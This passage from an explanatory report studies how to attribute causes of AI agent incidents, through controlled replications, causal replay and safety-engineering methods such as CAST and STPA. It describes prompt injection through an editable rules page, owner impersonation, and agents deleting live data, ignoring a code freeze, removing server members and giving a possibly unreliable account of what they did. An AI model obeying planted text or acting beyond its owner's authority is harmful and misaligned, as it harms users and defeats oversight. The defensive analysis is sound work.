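They then build two copies of the environment, identical except that the incident condition contains the hazard and the matched control does not. In the Replit replication, the test set-up recreates a table of executives in the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its bug fix wipes 1,206 records. In the control, the tests create their tables in a temporary database. After each session, a program checks whether the records are still in the database.

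For a model M, the effect of the hazard is the difference between two probabilities of harm:

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

The "do" means that the experimenters added or removed the hazard themselves, instead of comparing incidents that happened to have it with others that did not. The report is correct for model M if τ_M is greater than zero. Across the models Wang and colleagues tested, about half of the incident sessions ended with the live records gone, compared with none of the 15 control sessions.

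Such a comparison tests the report's claim only if the replication meets five conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | How the researchers check it |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable hazard | An agent can cause the harm in the incident condition | A scripted reckless agent causes it |
| Harm needs the hazard | No agent can cause the harm in the control | The same reckless agent causes none |
| Minimal difference | The two conditions differ only in the hazard | A program compares their files, tools and prompts |
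| Natural path | An agent that does the task normally meets the hazard | A model from another company reviews the path |
| Fidelity to the report | Every element comes from the report or a primary source, with neutral defaults for missing details | A record ties each element to a sentence of the report |

If the first three conditions hold, the difference in harm rates is an unbiased estimate of the hazard's effect in the replication. The other two determine whether the result applies to the original incident. For Replit, fidelity is the most doubtful condition. The agent said it had panicked over empty query results and run unauthorised commands, though its account may be unreliable. In the replication, the agent loses the data as a side effect of running tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a shared database is dangerous during ordinary debugging, but weaker evidence that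 SaaStr lost its data in this way.

The result does not make the shared database the only cause. The freeze was in force in both conditions, so the comparison could not show what ignoring it contributed. Other sessions suggest that ignoring it mattered too. When Wang and colleagues ran the replication in two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, both agents asked for permission because of the freeze and deleted nothing. Either a separate database or an agent that respected the freeze would have saved the records, so the shared database and the ignored freeze both pass the but-for test, and the experiment does not rank them.

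### What 108 replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five current models on them, usually three times in each condition. Depending on the model, 18% to 33% of incident sessions ended in the reported harm, against at most 1% of control sessions. For GPT-5.6-luna, the harm occurred in 64 of 357 incident sessions and 1 of 549 control sessions, so τ is about 17.9% − 0.2%, or 17.7 percentage points.

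The near-zero rate in the controls is largely built into the design, because the second validity condition requires a control in which even a reckless agent can do no harm. If the incident condition causes any harm, a difference is almost guaranteed. The more important finding is that ordinary agents doing ordinary tasks ran into the hazards in roughly a fifth to a third of sessions.

Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 96 of the 108 replications (89%), counting any replication with at least one harmful session. The five models reproduced it in 57 replications (53%) in the main runs. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and 16 more succeeded after the researchers allowed extra turns, restored missing product details or made similar changes. The main runs supported 32 of the reports' claims under a stricter standard, which required a statistically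 significant difference from the control.

Differences between replications explained 75% of the variance in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. The 2% reflects how much the five models differed from one another, so a weakness that all five share adds nothing to it, even if every incident depends on that weakness. A wider range of models would probably have raised the figure, since some harms appeared only with older or weaker models. The figures therefore do not show that the environment is usually the primary cause or that the model hardly matters.

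The averages also hide large differences in individual cases. GPT-5.6-luna deleted nothing in 60 further sessions of the Replit replication, although about half of the sessions across all models had ended in a deletion. A reviewer asking whether changing the model would help in that incident should use each model's results rather than the 2%.

### Changing one thing at the harmful step

A matched control shows that the hazard matters, but not why the agent failed to avoid it. To investigate why, Wang and colleagues took replications in which a model had repeatedly caused harm and changed one element at a time. In one version, a note after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, for instance that the tests would drop the live database. With this note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions and the other models in at most 62%. With a neutral note of the same length,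 harm occurred in 83% to 98% of sessions, so the extra text alone did not explain the improvement. Repeating the rule in the user's message was much less effective than the warning, and harm occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions.

To find the causes of individual failures, they then cut 208 harmful sessions at the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, five times with nothing changed and five times with each of several edits. Each edit made one change: it removed the task's request for the step, removed the pressure behind it, added a warning to the first or last tool output, repeated the rule in the user's message, or removed text written by a third party.

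An edit counted as revealing a cause if it at least halved the harm rate, the 95% confidence intervals for the unchanged and edited runs did not overlap, and a neutral note in the same place did not have the same effect. This test is demanding because, with five repeats of each version, the intervals separate only if the agent causes harm in all five unchanged repeats and in none of the edited ones. A factor that only made the harm more likely would usually be missed.

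At least one edit removed the harm in 118 of the 208 sessions. The table gives the main results; a session can appear in more than one of the first five rows.

| Finding | Evidence from the edits | Sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The task asked for the harmful step | Removing the request or its pressure worked | 63 |
| The agent never saw the hazard | A warning worked in either position | 53 |
| The agent needed the rule from the user | Repeating the rule worked | 32 |
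| The agent followed a third party's text, without an attacker | Removing the text worked | 21 |
| The agent followed an attacker's text | Removing the text worked | 13 |
| The agent saw the hazard and acted anyway | Harm in at least four of five repeats, and no edit worked | 42 |
| Rare slip | The agent seldom repeated the harmful step | 14 |

An attacker's text accounts for few sessions in the table partly because the table includes only sessions that ended in harm, and current models resisted most published injection attacks. The twelve replications of such attacks on commercial products caused harm in 2 of 180 sessions. A reviewer therefore cannot use the table to judge how important the planted text was in an incident where the agent followed it.

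In 62 of the 118 sessions for which the researchers found any cause, each of several edits was enough to remove the harm. Each edit therefore identified a but-for cause, and a form with space for one label would have left out at least one cause that passed the same test as the one recorded. The other 56 sessions look more suitable for a single label, but even they needed a hazard such as the shared database, since the harm almost never occurred in the controls. A reviewer can still choose one cause, for example because it is the easiest to fix, but needs a justification other than the replay.

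### Finding the decisive step

The single-edit test starts from a step that is already known to be harmful. *Causal Agent Replay*, which Shah published in June 2026, searches the whole run for the step that decided the outcome. It represents the run as a causal model:

- at step k, the agent is in a state s_k, which is everything its model can read;
- the model draws an action a_k from the probabilities it assigns to possible actions in that state;
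- the environment returns an observation o_k;
- at the end, a scoring function gives the outcome y a value between 0 and 1.

An experimenter can force a different action, replace an observation, edit the history, swap the model from some step onwards, or resample, which means keeping the state unchanged and having the same model choose again. The search is based on resampling. To test step k, the experimenter keeps the earlier steps fixed, resamples step k, and lets the agent continue to the end, repeating this many times. If many of these runs avoid the original failure, it was still avoidable at step k.

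In Shah's example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Resampling the confirmation can't prevent the refund, because the money has already gone. Resampling the decision can prevent it, but so can resampling the harmless lookup, because the agent then makes the decision again. A large effect from resampling a step is therefore not enough to show that the step caused the failure.

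Shah chooses the latest step at which resampling still has a measurable effect, called the point of commitment. In the example, that step is the decision to refund. This rule is closer to the legal doctrine of last clear chance than to the earliest controllable point. Zhang, Yin and colleagues instead choose the earliest decisive error, so two reviewers with the same replay results could name different steps.

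The method can also miss a decision that the agent makes every time. If a model always obeys a certain planted instruction, resampling produces the same refund in every run, and no step shows an effect. The experimenter then has to remove the instruction from the history. For failures that need two bad steps, Shah adds the Shapley shares described earlier. So far Shah has validated both methods only on artificial models with known answers. In one of them, the method correctly identified the middle of three steps as decisive.

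Other tools insert a correction instead of resampling. *DoVer* (2025) tests a suspected cause by changing the run and continuing it, which rescued 18% to 28% of failed runs on two sets of research tasks. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses similar interventions to score how responsible each step is for the failure. A rescue shows that the correction was enough to save the run, but not that the original step was the mistake, because a correction can also help an agent recover from an earlier error.

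Real failures may not have a decisive step. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and measured how often it still succeeded. In 17 runs, a single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success. In the other 30, the chance declined over many steps. Four AI judges had marked the first mistake in the same runs, but the chance of success did not fall at about two thirds of the steps they marked. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop.

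This is a serious problem for attribution software that works from logs, because a plausible error in a transcript may have done no harm. However, replay did not answer the same question reliably either. It took an average of about 331 restarts per run, and when Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure, it found the exact step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. They had more success finding a point after which the agent had almost no chance left, and did so for all 47 runs. When a failure builds up gradually, a reviewer can defend a statement such as "lost by step 20" more easily than a claim that one step caused it.

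All these methods also assume that the restored run matches the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment and restored each one several times. The restored copies matched one another in every case, but differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when a tool failed. Saving that position too removed every difference.

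Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no reported measurement of how often replays match the original run for any of the replay methods they examined, including Shah's. A reviewer should first replay the incident without any edits and compare the replay with the record. If the two differ, a change in the outcome after an edit may not have been caused by the edit.

### A proposed replay of the constitution incident

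A replay could help determine how much each mechanism contributed when Ash removed members from the Discord server. The proposed design below has one switch for each of the three mechanisms, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 conditions.

| Mechanism | As in the incident | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The constitution contains Negev's table of bans | Neutral text of the same length replaces the table |
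| Poor self-knowledge | Ash's memory contains a link to the constitution | The memory also notes that a non-owner can edit the page, and lists the latest edits |
| Authority confusion | Negev's request arrives as an ordinary chat message | A verified label identifies Negev as a non-owner who may not order removals |

Each run would start just before Negev asks Ash to enforce the bans, using a copy of Ash's files and chat history on a simulated server. In all eight conditions, the request would name the banned members, so that Ash could carry it out even without the table. A program would then check who was still on the server. With 30 runs per condition, there would be 240 runs in total. If Ash removed nobody in all 30 runs of a condition, the 95% upper bound on its removal rate would be about 11%.

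This incident is unusually suitable for a replay because Shapira and colleagues published the full Discord logs and Ash's model, Kimi K2.5, has publicly available weights. The team upgraded OpenClaw on 10 February, the day before Negev proposed the constitution, so the replay should use the newer version. Researchers would also need a copy of Ash's files from the point where the replay starts, because Ash could rewrite them.

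The results would provide real numbers for the kind of table that the previous section illustrated with invented ones. The four conditions without the ban table would show whether Negev's request was enough by itself. To test whether the ban table was enough by itself, the researchers could add a ninth condition in which nobody asks for anything and Ash reads the constitution during one of OpenClaw's periodic check-ins.

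Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) set a precedent for varying several factors at once. In *Propensity Inference*, they varied 12 features of test environments independently and estimated how much each changed the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by 23 language models. They warn against tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves and then removing the suspected cause from that version only, because the tuning may have picked out a lucky combination, in which case almost any change would reduce the misbehaviour. For Ash, the researchers should fix the wording in advance or tune it on conditions chosen at random from the eight.

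Authority confusion needs a further check, because a label that forbids removals might work just as another warning. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a "provenance swap", in which the text stays identical and only its stated source changes. Here, the same request would come from Negev in one version and from Ash's owner, Chris, in the other. If Ash complied equally often in both, it would not be using the difference between them.

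Even a clean result would cover only the last part of the incident, because a rerun that starts at the request leaves out Ash's earlier decision to write rules with a stranger. The real Negev also revised the document after each refusal, which a fixed script cannot do. A second model could play Negev, but its choices would add another source of variation.

### What replay cannot settle

The most common obstacle is missing information. Public reports seldom include the system prompt, the earlier conversation or the tool output just before the harmful action. Of the 51 claims that the five models did not reproduce at first, 11 needed a product detail that the report had left out, such as whether the interface displayed images in the agent's reply. Twelve replications never succeeded. In seven of these, the report described the destructive command but little of what had led to it, so the builders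 had to guess. A failed replication therefore does not show that the reported cause was wrong.

The original model may also be unknown or have changed since the incident. Few reports name the model and its version, so Wang and colleagues used current models in their main runs. Reproducing the harm with a current model shows that the suspected cause can produce it today, not that it did so in the original incident. A harm that current models don't reproduce may have been easy to cause with an older one. None of the five current models repeated a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer worth $441,000, but the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B did. A company reviewing its own incident should keep the model version with the logs and run the replay before the provider retires the model.

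Simulation adds more uncertainty because the details of a reconstruction can affect the result. When another model rebuilt 11 of the incidents from their records without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed on whether the incident repeated in only 6 cases. A result from a single reconstruction may therefore reflect the builder's guesses. For agents that delete files or change code, it is reassuring that ten of the replications were also run in Codex CLI and Claude Code, with harm rates close to those in the researchers' own set-up.

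Engineers cannot test some causes by running the agent again, because they cannot change those causes for the new run. They can rerun an agent with a separate database, but not with a company that reviews its products more carefully before release. The same is true of a shortage of staff, pressure to launch or a habit of approving every request. They can test the effects of a policy, but this does not show why the company adopted it or whether the company would have kept a different policy at the next deadline. Engineers also cannot yet remove a model's inability to separate instructions from data. Replays are therefore more likely to identify causes in prompts, files and permissions, which an experimenter can edit.

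## What do system-wide accident models offer in place of one cause?

Engineers can rerun an agent with a different prompt or permission, but they need other methods for causes such as a company's weak supervision of its products. Safety researchers have developed several methods, most of which produce a diagram of how defences or controls failed together. None requires a primary cause. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains that the assumptions in an accident model shape the analysis and therefore its results. For example, one model from the 1930s pictured an accident as five falling dominoes. Four of them mainly concerned the person involved, so investigators who used the model were likely to find a person at fault.

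### Reason's Swiss cheese

The British psychologist James Reason became interested in error in the early 1970s, when he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot while making tea as a hungry cat howled at the door. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his work moved from such slips to industrial disasters. In 1987 the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a set of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub, and Reason added holes to them. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety official, later suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese, and Reason published the picture in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

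In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a layer of defence, and each hole is a weakness in it. Harm occurs when the holes line up. AHRQ PSNet's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a US government glossary entry, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. One layer is a convention for marking left and right on scans. Another is the surgeon signing the correct site when they first meet the patient, and a third is a check of the records and the mark in the operating room.

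Reason distinguished active failures, which people make close to the accident, from latent conditions, which earlier decisions leave in the system. In the Replit case, the agent's commands correspond to the active failure and the shared database to the latent condition. Reason first used the term latent "errors", but changed it on Wreathall's advice because a reasonable decision can also create a weakness. He thought safety managers should concentrate on latent conditions because they can find these before an accident, whereas active failures are hard to predict. After studying disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, he added a path by which management decisions weaken the defences directly, without any front-line error. An agent incident can follow the same path if the agent correctly carries out a legitimate order and the result causes harm because of the system around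 it.

The picture doesn't show how to find holes in a real system. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann, two of the researchers who criticised this omission, developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which sorts causes into four levels. The table gives Ezell and colleagues' examples of each level, with a possible entry for the constitution incident.

| HFACS level | Example of a cause | Constitution incident |
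|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | Organisational processes | The research team opened the agents to strangers |
| Unsafe supervision | Planned inappropriate operations | Nobody had to approve Ash's removal of members |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Environmental factors | Ash's memory linked to a page that Negev could edit |
| Unsafe acts | Skill-based errors | Ash removed the members |

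The top level of HFACS is the organisation, so it has no obvious place for the company that trained Ash's model or the developer of OpenClaw. AcciMap, which comes from Rasmussen's work rather than Reason's, covers more parties. The analyst arranges decisions and events on levels that run from government at the top to equipment and surroundings at the bottom, and draws a line wherever one influenced another. For the constitution incident, one line could run from OpenClaw's design through the owner's settings to the link in Ash's memory. An AcciMap shows which decisions contributed to the harm, but not which mattered most.

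### When one model is behind every layer

The value of several layers depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose an agent has three checks, and each misses 10% of harmful instructions. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same instruction one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the checks share an underlying language model, and half of each check's misses are instructions that get past all three because of a weakness in that model. All three checks then fail together on about 5% of harmful instructions, fifty times as many, even though each check still misses 10%.

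The constitution incident comes close to this case. Ash judged whether to write rules with Negev, store the link, enforce the bans and carry out each removal. The same model made all four judgements from the same kind of input, so a reviewer who drew them on a timeline as four separate layers of defence would overstate how well defended the server was. Doug and Mira's agreement about the suspicious email has the same weakness, because both agents relied on one Discord account.

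A layer is more independent if it uses information that the others lack. In the surgery example, the patient knows which side hurts regardless of the scan. For an agent, a fixed user ID could provide this kind of information. When a non-owner posed as Ash's owner, Chris, Ash at first noticed that the Discord user ID did not match. The impersonation worked only in a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's user ID in the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. But the language model would still do the checking. A small program that compared IDs before a message reached the model would be a more independent layer, because the message's wording could not affect the result. It would still fail if someone stole the owner's account.

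The Swiss cheese model also treats the alignment of the holes as chance, and Perneger explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* that it draws attention to randomness as opposed to deliberate action. Negev's holidays don't fit this, since Negev designed them to avoid suspicion. An attacker who meets a barrier can also look for a way round it, as several researchers did before one of them managed to pass as Ash's owner. A defence that stopped half of all attempts at random would stop five in a row only about 3% of the time. It might reduce accidents, but it would hardly slow an attacker who can freely try again.

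### Reason's cautions

Reason himself wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant from the event in time and place. He had also observed that almost any investigation will reveal latent conditions, and that deeper investigations reveal more of them. A long list of latent conditions may therefore reflect a long investigation more than a badly run organisation. Other safety researchers warned in 2004 that investigations based on his model could become a witch-hunt for "latent offenders" when ordinary human error was the main factor.

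In 2006 Reason and colleagues conceded that no experiment could refute the Swiss cheese model, but added that he had never intended it as that kind of scientific theory. Its strength was that it gave people in different jobs a shared picture. Perneger's survey suggests that even people who say they are comfortable with the picture interpret it differently. He showed it without labels to health professionals who said this. They understood that the slices were barriers and the holes were failures, but only half read the arrow as a path towards an accident, and 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Most thought that mending a hole would improve safety, but few chose adding a barrier as a way to do so. The picture can help a reviewer think of questions, but it is not evidence that any particular barrier failed.

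### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejected the picture. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, she sees it as the domino model in new terms, assuming that barriers are independent and ending with an operator's unsafe act. They reply that critics consider only the 2000 picture. A 1995 version had two-way arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks, though Reason soon abandoned it.

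Leveson's own model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which she describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), centers on loss of control. In STAMP, an accident happens when a system leaves its safe limits because the controls meant to keep it there were inadequate. This can happen even when every component works as designed, because the problem can lie in how the components interact.

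A crash in Lexington, Kentucky, illustrates the model's four basic terms. In 2006 the crew of Comair flight 5191 took off from runway 26, which was too short for their aircraft, instead of runway 22.

- A **controller** is a person, organisation or machine that directs something else. The crew controlled the aircraft.
- A **control action** is what the controller does to direct it, such as taxiing to a runway or taking off.
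- **Feedback** is the information that comes back. The crew could have used the airport signs, the compass heading and the runway lights.
- A **process model** is the controller's picture of the thing it controls. The crew believed that they were on runway 22.

The crew's process model was wrong, and they explained away some of the feedback that could have corrected it. The runway was unlit, but they thought lights were out all over the airport.

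### How a CAST investigation works

CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is Leveson's method for investigating an accident with STAMP. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* apply it to the Lexington crash. The main steps in CAST are as follows.

1. Identify the loss, the hazard behind it and the safety constraint that the system violated. In Lexington, the constraint was that the system must prevent aircraft from using the wrong runway.
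2. Draw the control structure as its designers intended it to work, with each party's responsibilities, control actions and feedback.
3. Start with the physical events. Then take the direct controller, here the crew, and move outwards to other parties as each inadequate control needs explaining.
4. For each party, record its responsibility, its inadequate control actions, the flaws in its process model and the context in which it acted. With people, ask why their actions made sense to them at the time.
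5. Look for failures of coordination and for changes that made the system riskier over time.
6. Recommend changes, give someone responsibility for each, and check later whether they worked.

Step 3 extended the Lexington analysis well beyond the cockpit. The crew's chart did not show how construction had changed the taxi route. The airport had faxed Comair a notice of the changes, but under the airline's procedures it did not reach the crew. The air traffic controller was handling both the tower and the radar. National managers had said that two people should share these jobs, but only verbally, and local managers took the guidance for a preference. The airport authority assumed that confused pilots would complain, but it had no way to hear from them.

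The NTSB's probable cause was that the crew failed to use the available cues to establish where they were and failed to check that they were on the correct runway. The contributing factors it listed were the crew's conversation on unrelated matters and the federal regulator's failure to require a specific clearance for each runway crossing. The CAST analysis lists 31 inadequate control actions by ten parties, and only four of those actions were the crew's.

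The CAST total is eight times the NTSB's, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a statement of probable cause is a summary and the CAST list is a full working analysis. The analyst, Paul Nelson, was a Comair pilot, and pilots have an interest in explanations that include causes outside the cockpit. The more useful difference is that almost every entry in the CAST analysis points to someone who could act. For example, the airport could set up a channel for pilots' reports, whatever anyone concludes about the crew.

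One entry in the slides is that the airline believed its cost-cutting tactics "had no connection to safety". An organisation's belief is harder to establish than a pilot's, and an analyst can nearly always think of one that fits what the organisation did. Reviewers should therefore mark which entries come from records or interviews and which are inferences.

### A short CAST analysis of the constitution incident

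In the constitution incident, the loss was members' access to the Discord server. The violated constraint was that Ash should use its powers over the server only as its owner allowed. The table treats the set-up as an ordinary deployment, but the research team exposed its agents to strangers on purpose, so it understood the risk better than the owner's row suggests.

| Party | Responsibility | Inadequate control action | Mistaken picture of the system | Missing feedback |
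|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Train the model to give a text no more authority than its source has | Released a model that enforced a non-owner's rules | Refusals seen in testing will hold when strangers try other wording | Reports on how the model behaves with strangers in real use |
| Framework developer | Help owners keep control of an agent's standing rules | Let agents rewrite their own instructions and link them to outside pages | Only the owner and trusted people will talk to the agent | Notice that an owner has opened an agent to strangers |
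| Owner | Decide who may command Ash and supervise how it uses its powers | Put Ash on a shared server without requiring approval for removals | Ash can tell its owner's orders from other people's | Alerts when Ash's rules change and before it removes anyone |
| Agent | Use its powers only as its owner permits | Removed members from the server | Negev may set the rules, and the linked page still contains the rules they agreed | Each speaker's verified role and the page's edit history |

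The entries for actions come from the case study and its description of OpenClaw. The mistaken pictures in the first three rows are inferences. The framework developer's row is the most doubtful, since OpenClaw's security advice shows that somebody had foreseen the danger. The developer's picture may therefore have been accurate but its control weak, because an owner can ignore a written warning.

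Authority confusion and poor self-knowledge are both errors in the agent's process model, the first about who may direct Ash and the second about Ash's own rules. Prompt injection, the third mechanism, is a corrupted input, so it belongs elsewhere in the diagram. OpenClaw showed the model Ash's main configuration files on every turn, and Ash's memory file held the link to Negev's page. A stranger could therefore change the agent's input through that page. The Lexington crew's outdated chart was also a bad input that supported a false belief, though nobody had falsified the chart.

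This arrangement helps answer the earlier question of whether the three mechanisms are really one cause. One corrupted input can distort two parts of a process model, so connected mechanisms can still need different repairs. An alert about edits would correct Ash's picture of its rules, and a verified label on Negev's messages would clear up its confusion about Negev's authority, but neither repair would fix the other problem.

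Some of the planted text could also change the control structure. One of Negev's invented holidays, "Agents & Humans Relay Day", allowed Ash to send professional emails on request without permission. If Ash adopted that rule, the owner lost a control action without knowing it. Ash then passed the link to Jarvis, which gave Negev a way to influence a second agent. Reviewers can show such changes by drawing the structure twice, once with the communication links that were supposed to exist and once with the links that did exist. The MIT slides do this for a midair collision over Überlingen, Germany. For the constitution incident, the second drawing would show an unintended link from Negev to Ash's rules.

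The term "process model" fits a language model less neatly than it fits a pilot or a thermostat. Investigators can ask a pilot what he believed, and engineers can read a thermostat's stored temperature, but for Ash they have only its behaviour and its own reports. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on lessons from disasters for AI, leaves open whether STAMP's tools need changing for AI systems, which developers often specify through examples rather than procedures. Until someone settles that question, it is safer to record that Ash treated Negev as entitled to set rules than that Ash believed Negev was entitled to.

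### Using the same ideas before an accident

STAMP also has a method for finding hazards in advance, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the system states that could lead to them, and then draws the control structure. The next step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe, and the last is to work out what could bring that about. Control actions can be unsafe in four ways, which for Ash's power to remove members might look like this:

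- Ash does not remove someone when it should, such as a person who is threatening others.
- Ash removes someone when it should not.
- Ash removes someone at the wrong time, for example before the owner has reviewed the complaint.
- Ash continues for too long, for example by enforcing a temporary ban after it has expired.

An owner could have compiled this list before giving Ash the power. The second entry would have led the owner to ask who might cause a wrongful removal, without anyone having to predict holidays or constitutions.

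Recent work has begun to apply STPA to AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) go through the parts of a control loop and provide prompts for finding AI-specific causes in each. Their worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They stress that an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. Their framework covers only a simple control system in operation, and they list multiple agents and mixed human-AI controllers among the cases they have not fully addressed. The constitution incident involved several agents and several people who could influence them.

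*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to help with safety analysis. The controllers include the language model, the software that checks its output and the engineer on call. The hazards include a constitution that changes between runs and a tampered description that steers the analysis. These are close to what happened to Ash, although the software does a quite different job. The match suggests that STPA can reveal this kind of weakness without an attack having to happen first, but it doesn't show that an owner would have acted on the finding.

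Both projects look for hazards in advance, so they offer little evidence on how well CAST explains an agent incident after the fact. Evidence on that question has to come from other fields.

### Comparisons on the same accident

In *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter compared AcciMap, HFACS and STAMP on a disaster at New Zealand's Mangatepopo gorge, where six students and their teacher drowned on a guided walk. The results differed significantly, but separate analysts applied the three methods, so some of the differences may have come from the analysts rather than the methods. Salmon and colleagues recommended adding failure categories suited to the field to AcciMap, which would combine its wide view with the checklist that makes HFACS easier to code.

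In a later experiment, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested how consistently analysts used AcciMap, STAMP-CAST and a newer method, AcciNet. They compared each analyst's results with that analyst's earlier ones and found no meaningful overall difference in consistency between the methods. A reviewer therefore has little reason to expect that switching from AcciMap to CAST will make their own findings more stable. In a companion study of validity, *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme and colleagues concluded that researchers still need to show that the methods work if people are to use them with confidence.

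An analysis that uses a system-wide method may still find few causes at the higher levels of the system. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019), a review of nearly two decades of published analyses, found more contributory factors at the lower levels, among equipment, staff and operating procedures, than at the higher ones. There may really be more causes at the lower levels, but incident records also tend to describe the people and machines at the scene in more detail than the decisions of distant managers, and the review called for better reporting systems. Records of an agent incident would have the same gap, because an activity log contains hundreds of the agent's steps and perhaps nothing about why its owner chose the settings.

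A company would also want to know whether CAST's recommendations prevent more incidents than those of a simpler review, and how many working hours CAST takes. The Mangatepopo comparison and the reliability test don't show this, because they counted or matched the factors analysts found and did not measure later safety.

### Cost, frame and responsibility

A full analysis requires a lot of labour and access to the organisations involved. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes methods such as STPA as labour-intensive and argues that their cost, not their value, limits their use. The Lexington analysis covered an airline, a chart publisher, an airport and several parts of the federal regulator, but a company reviewing its own agent can seldom question the people who trained the model. Even road collisions in the UK have no national investigator, unlike air, sea and rail accidents, according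 to *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, in which Stanton, Salmon and colleagues use the Uber crash to compare methods.

For a minor incident, a reviewer can fill in only the rows for the agent and its owner. That takes far less work and still separates what the agent did from what it was missing. The full structure is worth the effort when the harm was severe, when several organisations share control, or when the same kind of incident keeps happening after a fix.

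Language models could reduce the work, but they add a risk particular to agent incidents. A model that analyses the logs of the constitution incident has to read Negev's planted text. It might treat some of that text as instructions, or accept the document's claims about the banned members as facts. The reviewer should at least check the model's conclusions against the original record.

A detailed diagram can also make people overconfident. *Unsafe at any AUC* warns that an analysis is valid only within the boundaries it sets, and that people may assume a system is safe because it passed a STAMP analysis. For example, if the analyst of the constitution incident leaves out Discord, the table will look complete even though it lists no controls on the attacker's account.

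The more political objection is that when ten parties contributed, each can blame the other nine. Shapira and colleagues argue that responsibility for agents is already neither clearly attributable nor enforceable, and a blame-free list of 31 failures might make that worse. CAST partly avoids this by first listing what each party was responsible for, but it does not decide how much anyone owes. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes certified records for systems of several agents, uses the same evidence for both a blame-free analysis for learning and a separate account of who contributed and how much, for liability, insurance and regulation. Keeping them apart is sensible, provided that somebody produces the second account, because a CAST diagram alone can explain how a company harmed its customers without holding the company accountable.

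### Ranking recommendations instead of causes

The lack of a primary cause matters less if the goal is to choose what to change. Recommendations are easier to rank than causes, because a reviewer can compare what each would prevent, what it would cost and who could carry it out. The ranking can also stay the same when the causes are uncertain. The next table gives the expected effect of four changes on the removals under each of the three earlier models of Ash's behaviour. The models differ in how much the removals depended on the planted ban table and on Negev's request.

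| Change | Both were needed | Either was enough | The request alone was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep non-owners off Ash's channels | Prevents them | Prevents them | Prevents them |
| Require the owner's approval for each removal, enforced by a program outside the model | Prevents them if the owner refuses | Prevents them if the owner refuses | Prevents them if the owner refuses |
| Block non-owners' orders in chat | Prevents them | Fails | Prevents them |
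| Give Ash a fixed copy of the rules | Prevents them unless Negev sends the table by chat | Fails | Fails |

The first two changes work in every column, so a reviewer can recommend them without settling which cause was primary. If the agent serves only its owner, keeping strangers out takes away nothing the agent needs and should come first. An agent that manages a public server has to deal with strangers, so the approval step should come first. A fixed copy of the rules is easy to add and worth having, but it should not delay either of the stronger changes. Better training by the model provider could help many owners at once, but an individual owner can only ask for it.

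An approval step can breed the same automation complacency as the operator's job in Tempe, so someone has to check whether the change is working, which is CAST's last step. The owner could occasionally insert a removal that nobody should approve and record how often it is approved.

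## Do blameless postmortems work when the actor is an AI agent?

A CAST analysis depends on people explaining why their actions made sense to them, and they may keep quiet if an honest answer could get them fired. Many software companies try to prevent this with blameless postmortems, which are written incident reviews that look for conditions to change without faulting individuals. John Allspaw, a former chief technology officer of the online marketplace Etsy, explained the practice in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

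According to Allspaw, when a company punishes mistakes, engineers stop trusting their managers and leave out details that could get them into trouble. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, hidden weaknesses stay in place, and further errors become more likely. Etsy therefore let engineers whose actions had contributed to an accident describe, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and assumed, and how they understood the order of events. These engineers also helped choose the repairs, since Allspaw considers people the best experts on their own errors.

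### What the document contains

*Postmortem Culture* is a chapter in Google's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. It defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions. The writer of a blameless postmortem assumes that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had.

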